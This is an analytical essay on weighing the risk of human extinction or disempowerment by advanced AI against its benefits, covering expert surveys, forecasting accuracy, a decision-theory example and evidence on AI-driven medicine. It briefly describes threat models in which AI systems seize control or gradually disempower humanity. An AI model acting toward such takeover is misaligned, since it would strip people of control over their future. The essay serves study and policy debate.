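# Weighing the risk of extinction or disempowerment by advanced AI against its possible benefits when probabilities are uncertain

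## What is being weighed, and why is the uncertainty called deep?

In debates about AI risk, "advanced AI" usually means computer systems that could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and "superintelligence" means systems that would far surpass people at it. Some researchers expect such systems to cure most diseases and make the world much richer. Some, often the same researchers, think the systems might kill everyone, or leave humanity alive but with no say in its future. Companies and governments have to choose whether to build these systems soon, later or not at all, and nobody can give them a well-founded probability for the good outcomes or the bad ones.

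People who have thought about this choice for years reach opposite answers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a global ban. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since disease, ageing and other causes already kill about 170,000 people a day. They disagree partly about probabilities and partly about how good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

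### The outcomes

Extinction means the death of all humans. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why nobody survives, even though people live all over the planet and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. An extinction scenario need not involve a hostile AI. In one, an AI system lowers global temperatures because computers run faster in the cold, and wipes out humanity by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, cite this as an example of how participants in a forecasting tournament reasoned, and they think it is no better than anyone else's speculation.

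Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses control over its own future. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a version that might look pleasant for a long time. AI systems take over nearly all paid work, the economy grows fast, and people live well on dividends or state payments. But AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, until almost all activity serves purposes that no human chose or understands. In a harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. Sienicki and Sienicki count handing decisions to machines as disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of taking those decisions back.

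Existential catastrophe is the wider term, covering both extinction and any equally permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Suppose a war fought with AI-designed weapons destroys industrial society, and the survivors live by subsistence farming and never manage to rebuild. That would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, and without any AI system in charge. The requirement of permanence is difficult to apply, because even a terrible collapse that lasts for centuries is not existential in this sense if it ends in recovery.

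Disempowerment may not always count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. If that value is measured by the best future still open, a world run by AI systems might have lost nothing, because the systems could still bring about that future if they wanted to, however unlikely this is. The verdict under an expected-value measure depends on how good a future one expected beforehand. Carlsmith leaves the problem unresolved.

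An optimistic scenario is a future in which advanced AI stays safe and greatly improves health, wealth or security. In Bostrom's version, doctors regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease has destroyed, and cancer treatments eliminate every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. Rejuvenation therapies lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. AI advice helps governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

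### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

"Risk" has two meanings in this literature. Safety engineers mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI. Decision theorists often use the word more narrowly, for a situation in which one knows the odds, such as a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls.

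Now suppose the urn still holds 100 balls, all red or black, but nobody knows how many are red. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, a term that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work. One can list the urn's possible contents but has no probabilities to attach to them.

Deep uncertainty is broader. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, applies the term when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how the system works, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. In the urn example, the players would also be arguing about whether the ball comes from this urn and whether the prize is worth having. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use the term more narrowly, as a synonym for ambiguity. The broader sense fits advanced AI better because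 the disputes about AI extend to models and values.

**Extinction or disempowerment by AI has no base rate.** An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might shift by about 20% depending on which records the insurer uses, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. The risk from asteroids is harder to estimate because nobody has recorded an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. But astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how frequency falls with size.

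Nothing comparable exists for AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the lack of relevant historical data makes it harder to estimate the risk of losing control of AI. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, borrowed data from other kinds of event. The resulting starting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons are used and how they are combined. Freitas Groff concludes that there is a case for concern that does not rest on speculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from such comparisons about the central unknowns, which are whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it. The top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which seems to favour their view as far as any single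 estimate is concerned.

**Disputed causal models.** A good enough theory can partly make up for missing data, as physics does for asteroids. AI developers have no such theory of their own systems. This is because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, developers create a modern AI model by fitting billions or trillions of adjustable numbers to data, rather than by assembling parts whose functions they understand. They therefore have no blueprint from which they could predict how the model will behave.

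Researchers also disagree about the route from capable AI to catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts older accounts, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with newer ones, in which human influence erodes bit by bit. The choice between these accounts changes what one has to estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome in a way that amounts to this:

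P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without any such catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means an identifiable civilisation-scale disaster, so disempowerment that leaves people comfortable belongs in the last term. Someone who models only sudden takeovers will set that term to zero, perhaps without noticing.

Testing current systems has not settled the argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the tests most relevant to loss of control and rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak. It attributes this rating to the tests being immature and warns against reading it as a finding of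 low risk.

**Disputed values.** Even people who agreed on every probability could disagree about what to do. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that matter are those on people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is then terrible mainly because billions of people die early, and a cure for ageing is worth a great deal because it would save many of the same people. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, so the loss from extinction also includes every generation that would have followed. People also disagree about how bad disempowerment would be if humans still lived comfortably.

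Deep uncertainty still leaves some credible information. Dominitz and Manski warn against discarding it by treating too much as possible, and against the opposite mistake of "incredible certitude", a strong belief with no credible basis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for decision-makers: acting early on thin evidence may produce useless or harmful policies, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed.

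### Expected utility and two kinds of discounting

The standard way to combine values with probabilities is to calculate expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, all things considered, so it need not rise in proportion to money or years of life.

Dominitz and Manski start by listing the options and the possible states of the world, and giving each option a value in each state. They then eliminate every dominated option, meaning one that some alternative at least equals in every state and beats in at least one. Nearly everyone accepts that step, but there is no uniquely correct way to choose among the options that remain. The best-known method is to assign each state a subjective probability (a degree of belief) and take the option with the highest expected utility. Other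 rules don't require a single probability for each state, and they matter a good deal for AI, but expected utility is the natural place to start.

"Discounting" can mean two different changes to this calculation, and a person can accept either one and reject the other. Time discounting reduces the value given to later benefits and harms. At 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in 100 years counts for about 5% of what it would count for today (1 divided by 1.03 to the power of 100). Probability discounting changes how these values are weighted, by ignoring very unlikely outcomes or giving them less weight than is proportional to their probability.

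### A running example

The following example has two states of the world and three options. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Extinction has a value of 0, a world without advanced AI 50, and a flourishing future with AI 100. Building advanced AI now goes well in the "easy" state and ends in extinction in the "hard" state, which has probability p.

| Option | Easy | Hard | Expected value | At p = 10% | At p = 50% | At p = 90% |
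| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed (build now) | 100 | 0 | 100(1 − p) | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Delay (build after a period of safety work) | 80 | 40 | 80 − 40p | 76 | 60 | 44 |
| Halt (do not build) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A delayed success is worth 80 instead of 100 because people die or go without the benefits in the meantime. In the hard state, the safety work produces a fix half the time, which gives 80. Otherwise, the builders go ahead without one and everyone dies, which gives 0. The 40 in the table is the average of those two results. The expected value of delay is therefore 80(1 − p) + 40p, or 80 − 40p.

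Proceed is best when p is below 1/3, where 100 − 100p is greater than 80 − 40p. Halt is best when p is above 3/4, where 80 − 40p is less than 50. Delay is best in between. Someone who compared only proceed and halt would find them tied at p = 1/2 and miss that delay is better than either. But if the safety work never found a fix, delay would be worth 80 in the easy state and 0 in the hard one, and proceed would dominate it.

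The thresholds also depend on the value of 50 given to a world without advanced AI. That value means being indifferent between such a world and a coin toss between flourishing and extinction. Many people would refuse that toss, and some would gladly take it. Suppose that a world without advanced AI is worth only 20. Halt now then gives 20 in both states, while delay still gives 80 or 40. Delay is better in both states, so halt is dominated and delay is preferable at every value of p.

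Now suppose that a world without advanced AI is worth 90. Delay is never the best option, because even its better result is worth only 80. Proceed is best if p is below 10%, and otherwise halt is. Suppose also that all we know about p is that it lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, the spread that Freitas Groff found for a related question. With the status quo at 20 or 50, proceed is best across that whole range, so the disagreement about p doesn't affect the choice. With the status quo at 90, the range includes values on both sides of the 10% threshold, so the disagreement does affect it. The choice therefore depends as much on the value given to the status quo as on the probability.

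That value is itself hard to set, because a world without advanced AI has its own risks. Bostrom describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories", since people who forgo superintelligence still die of other causes and face other existential risks. His simplest model gives people alive today an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it goes well. If only those years count, the status quo scores about 3 on the example's scale, and proceed beats halt for any p up to 97%. Someone who cares mostly about future generations, and thinks they could flourish without advanced AI, might choose a number above 90.

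Probability discounting also starts to matter when the status quo is near the top of the scale. If the status quo is at 99.9, proceeding beats halting only if p is below 0.1%. At a p of 0.5%, halting is therefore better, unless one ignores that probability as too small to count, which makes proceeding better. If the status quo is at 50, proceeding is better whether or not one ignores the 0.5%.

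## How likely is a catastrophe, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

In the running example, the best option depends on p, the probability that building advanced AI now ends in extinction. None of the main surveys measures exactly that, but several groups of researchers have asked experts about similar outcomes. The median answers range from under 1% to 25%.

### What people have estimated

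In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about the risk of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years (over 800 million people today). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median AI expert on the panel put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while rapid progress means that by then it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The estimates were 1% and 5% for a catastrophe by 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for one by 2030.

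The same experts gave a median probability of 62% that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Some forecasters gave low probabilities for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity partly because they expected these smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

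*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports an older and much larger survey of AI researchers in general. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median probability they gave that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

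The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, required far more work from its participants. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI, made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, with prize money for doing it well. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so they rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The tournament counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

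*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. So when the team, based at University College London, surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, it didn't ask for probabilities. The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. Another 4.0% concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% disempowerment. The most common worry, at 10.6%, was malicious use by people. The team concludes that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology.

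That 3.4% is a share of answers, so it can't be compared with the 5% probability from 2023. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud or job losses, because those seem nearer or far more likely. The London survey is good evidence of researchers' priorities, but little evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

| When | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
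| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts on the forecasting panel | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
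| June–October 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

The outcomes in the table differ greatly in severity, and news reports often use "catastrophe" for even smaller ones. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The panel's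 much lower estimate of 1% by 2030 was for an outcome with a death threshold about 800 times as high.

The summit question didn't mention a cause, so the 25% figure is not strictly about AI, and it combines predictions about different outcomes. One attendee had mainly nuclear war and the collapse of civilisation in mind. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, but wasn't sure disempowerment would make the future bad. A third would not call an outcome disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

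Only the tournament and the 2026 panel used the same threshold and forecast year. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% in 2022, and the panel's gave 2% or 10% in 2026, depending on the speed of progress. The lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups contained different people and the 2022 group of AI experts was small. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had also attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common.

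Wording also changes the answers. In 2023 the AI Impacts team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", but 10% when the stated cause was human inability to control future AI systems. The narrower event can't be more probable, because every extinction through loss of control of AI is also an extinction caused by AI. Forecasts of when machines would outperform humans at every task also varied with the wording. Respondents who named the year by which this had a 50% chance of happening put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

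The largest wording effect comes from a tournament-related survey of the public. Some people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Katja Grace, the lead researcher on the 2023 survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She replies that this effect has turned up only once, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. That would be odd if the 5% were just a careless way of saying the chance is tiny. This seems to me a good reason not to divide the experts' figures by a million.

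The estimates also depend on who chooses to answer. The summit drew people who had already chosen to devote their careers to existential risk. About 15% of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey did so, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because so many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts has a fairly strong answer. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, and the median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of advanced AI. Worried volunteers therefore can't explain the median, although they may have raised the mean.

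The best decision can depend on whether one uses a survey's median or its mean. If the summit answers are used as p in the running example, proceeding is best at the median of 25%, but delay is best at the mean of 34%, which is just above the 1/3 threshold. With the status quo at 90, the best option also changes for the 2023 survey, from proceeding at its median of 5% to halting at its mean of 16%. The mean is the right input for an expected utility calculation if every respondent is equally likely to be right, but the median is safer if a few extreme answers are careless.

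### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the 2022 forecasts. The experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress. For three tests of AI systems, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had put the probability of the eventual results between 21% and 44%, and the superforecasters between 7% and 20%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four outcomes, the average probability was 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters.

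By contrast, they overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than there turned out to be. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

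Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the AI experts' smaller errors about AI progress don't show that their higher risk estimates deserve more trust. Different expectations about the speed of progress don't explain most of the disagreement either. In a follow-up survey that Hadshar reports, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, while the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median was lower than the experts' median without it.

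Four months of argument did not resolve the groups' disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, and did so more freely where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They may be right, but the same pattern would also appear without any such bias if people disagreed mainly about what happens once AI surpasses humans, since questions about the next few years wouldn't reveal that disagreement.

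### The argument that such numbers should not guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters can't justify these estimates to a sceptic using the record of similar events, because there is no such record for extinction by AI. Nor can forecasters calculate the probability from a trusted theory, because nobody understands AI progress and its governance well enough. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't tell us whether people could control that AI.

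That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's track record could be good enough to make it credible. Someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting extinction. And for very unlikely events, ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggeration. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one of them never reports a number below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing the better forecaster ahead. Under the Brier score, another common measure of accuracy, it would take about a trillion.

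This example is about probabilities below 1%, but many of the disputed probabilities are higher. By the same calculation, a forecaster who never went below 10% would fall behind after roughly ten thousand forecasts under the logarithmic score. That error would be much easier to detect, but the tournament has so far produced only 38 answers, none about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure where a probability lies between 0.01% and 1% therefore has reason to report a figure near 1%. Election results would soon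 expose a shared bias among election forecasters, but there are no comparable results to correct forecasts of extinction.

They also argue that a democratic state acts illegitimately if it restricts people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, anyone who wants to restrict AI development must therefore justify the high estimates, even if opponents offer no justification for low ones. They don't object to companies using the forecasts privately, and they want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

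### Replies to the argument

People who decline to estimate a probability still rely on one when they make a decision. AI Impacts argues that a government that rushes or regulates any technology is betting on some guess about its harms and benefits. In the running example, an official who wants the highest expected value and chooses to proceed is acting as if p were below 1/3. Leaving the number unstated makes that assumption harder for others to check. Calling the risk "negligible" is also an estimate, though a vague one. Even decision rules that don't use a single probability require some view about which possibilities to take seriously.

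A reader of the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. The essay describes restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can forecast the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that restrictions would increase it. This objection seems correct about the prediction, but it doesn't answer the claim about legitimacy, which would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions even if both sides were equally ignorant.

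Weak evidence for an estimate of the risk does not show that the risk is small. Suppose a study puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and a critic shows that its method was worthless. The probability might then be 0.1% or 40%. If those two values seem equally likely, the average is about 20%, which is higher than the original estimate. Anyone who concludes from this uncertainty that the risk is close to zero needs a separate argument that catastrophes of this kind are very improbable to begin with.

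Surveys can still be informative even if their estimates are inaccurate. Until AI researchers gave these answers, people could say that nobody in the field took extinction seriously, and AI Impacts counts correcting that belief as one of the main benefits. Grace describes the figures as rough estimates. They show that informed people disagree widely and that many of them don't consider the risk negligible, but they give no good reason to use 5% in a calculation rather than 2% or 15%.

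### Shrinking an unreliable estimate

A sceptic can argue that the risk is small by using Bayesian shrinkage, a standard statistical method for handling unreliable estimates. The method combines an estimate with a prior, which is what one believed before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result is to the prior.

Suppose an analyst estimates that a new charity programme does 100 units of good, with a standard error of 100. Suppose also that many earlier programmes had effects centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 10. If both sets of numbers follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is

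100 × 10² / (10² + 100²) = 100 × 100 / 10,100 ≈ 1

The analyst's estimate of 100 shrinks to about 1 because its error is ten times the spread of the earlier results. It would shrink to 50 if the error were 10, and only to 99 if the error were 1. Someone who ignored the prior would tend to fund the programme with the least accurate estimate.

The same reasoning seems to apply to AI. Predictions of extinction are extreme, the evidence behind them is poor, and most past predictions of doom have been wrong. If the prior is centred on "no catastrophe", even an alarming estimate will shrink to almost nothing.

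### Is a prior of "no catastrophe" justified?

The charity calculation works because the analyst has seen many earlier programmes and knows how their results varied. For AI, the analyst has to choose a comparison. Freitas Groff's comparisons gave starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Suppose our evidence about AI is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That evidence would raise a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 0.1%, and one of 1 in 6 to about 67%. In the running example, the lower figure favours proceeding and the higher one favours delay, so the decision depends on the choice of starting probability.

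The tournament's results give the sceptic some support. Predicting no change did as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then did not happen. But expecting little change would have done badly on the AI questions, where progress exceeded what most participants thought likely. Presuming that dramatic events are rare is reasonable for world affairs over the next few years, but much less secure over 75 years and for a technology that has repeatedly advanced faster than forecasters expected.

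Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be left to observe our extinction. It does suggest that natural hazards such as asteroids are unlikely to wipe out a species like ours in any given century, but it covers no period in which machines more capable than people existed. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They argue that we can't yet list the possible AI disasters, let alone assign probabilities to them. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They expect this to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency, but they support it with a mathematical model rather than a trial.

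The result in the charity example also depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. A prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10 gives a true value of 100 or more a chance of less than one in a hundred billion trillion. That may be reasonable for charity programmes, but it would be a strange assumption about advanced AI, where the possibilities under discussion include both extinction and an end to most disease. Anyone who adopts such a prior for AI has all but ruled out both outcomes before looking at any evidence.

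A sceptical prior must apply to good outcomes as well as bad ones. In the running example, suppose we distrust all dramatic predictions and shrink each outcome's distance from the status quo value of 50 to a tenth. The value of flourishing falls from 100 to 55, and the value of extinction rises from 0 to 45. The thresholds for p remain at 1/3 and 3/4, because the value of every option has moved towards 50 in the same proportion. But if we adjust only the value of extinction and leave flourishing at 100, proceeding becomes the best option for any p up to about 53%, and halting is never best.

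## How well supported are the optimistic scenarios?

In the running example, a flourishing future with AI is worth 100, twice as much as a world without advanced AI. We need as much evidence for that value as for p. No superintelligence has yet produced benefits such as curing a disease, so forecasts of the benefits share the main weakness of forecasts of extinction, which is that there are no past cases to check them against.

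### The case for very fast progress

Dario Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in optimism, but he also writes at length about the dangers. His case in *Machines of Loving Grace* starts from an AI system more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. The system could work alone for weeks and direct experiments in real laboratories. Millions of copies would run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

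The argument about medicine depends on how biology advances. Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method derived from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. A few researchers make most such discoveries, often years later than they could have, so Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits the rate of discovery. If so, powerful AI might make these discoveries at least ten times as often, and 50 to 100 years of medical progress would take five to ten.

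Amodei's guesses for that period include reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that the list follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

Amodei is less confident about wealth. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which would make their economies about six times as large after ten years. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions and half from new technology spreading, as mobile phones did in Africa. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, so there is a precedent for half that rate. But governments would have to follow AI's economic advice, corrupt officials would have to refrain from blocking it, and countries would have to build the factories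 and power stations. Automation could also make it harder for poor countries to industrialise.

Optimists also hope that AI will protect civilisation from other dangers. Vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt to any germ would help in a pandemic, and cheaper clean energy would slow climate change. There is much weaker support for the hope that AI would prevent war. In Bostrom's scenario, AI advice helps governments avoid war, but Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because it can help both sides of a conflict and would improve propaganda and surveillance. His hopes for peace and democracy depend on a coalition of democracies getting ahead in AI and then sharing the benefits widely, and scientific discoveries would not guarantee that.

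### From laboratory results to treatments

AI has advanced fastest in subjects where people can check answers quickly, such as mathematics. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

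Results in biology need laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI published a test in which GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, designed small proteins meant to attach to five human proteins. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

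To become a medicine, a protein that binds to its target must also reach the right tissue, be safe and help patients. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, points out that databases list more than a million molecules known to act on biological targets, but only thousands of drugs are on the market.

Diagnosis looks closer to practical use. In a test by Microsoft, its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from a medical journal. Doctors got 36% right with reference materials and 22% without (박, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026). On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. But the doctors were generalists, and hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulations, which did not establish any effect on patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).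 Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

No drug discovered by AI had full approval in the United States by November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. One of the most promising candidates is rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, its developer, Insilico Medicine, went from choosing a biological target to naming a drug candidate in about 18 months, compared with the typical three to five years. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on a placebo. A larger trial began in September 2026, and its main results are due around October 2029. AI may therefore have saved 1.5 to 3.5 years at the start, but the larger trial alone will take about three years.

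Most drug candidates also fail in human trials. About 70% pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third, so only six or seven in every hundred get through all three. If AI doubled the pass rate in the second phase, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many working drugs. Doubling the number of candidates instead would mean paying for twice as many trials. Shaywitz and colleagues modelled such improvements and also found that success around the second phase matters most, yet much AI work goes into finding molecules. They call AI's clinical effect so far "disappointingly limited". AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in the first phase, but Bilodeau (2026) warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the advantage might not last.

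The history of drug research also gives reason to doubt Amodei's argument. Genomics and other major advances did not obviously make drug research more productive overall, so ten times as many such advances might not bring ten times as many cures. Amodei could answer that each of those advances sped up only part of the work, whereas powerful AI would do nearly all of it.

Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the effect. Regulators approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months. Shaywitz replies that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster so that researchers learn sooner whether a drug worked. Amodei's argument seems right for infections, where trials can show within months that a good vaccine works, but it is much weaker for ageing. A treatment that adds decades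 of life could take decades to prove, unless researchers find a biomarker, a measurable sign in the body that predicts the result early. Amodei thinks reliable biomarkers of ageing may be the most important missing piece. But to validate a biomarker, researchers generally have to compare it with the eventual outcome, which takes time. Much longer lives, the largest benefit in Bostrom's model of the choice, are therefore among the hardest benefits to deliver quickly.

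### What forecasters expect

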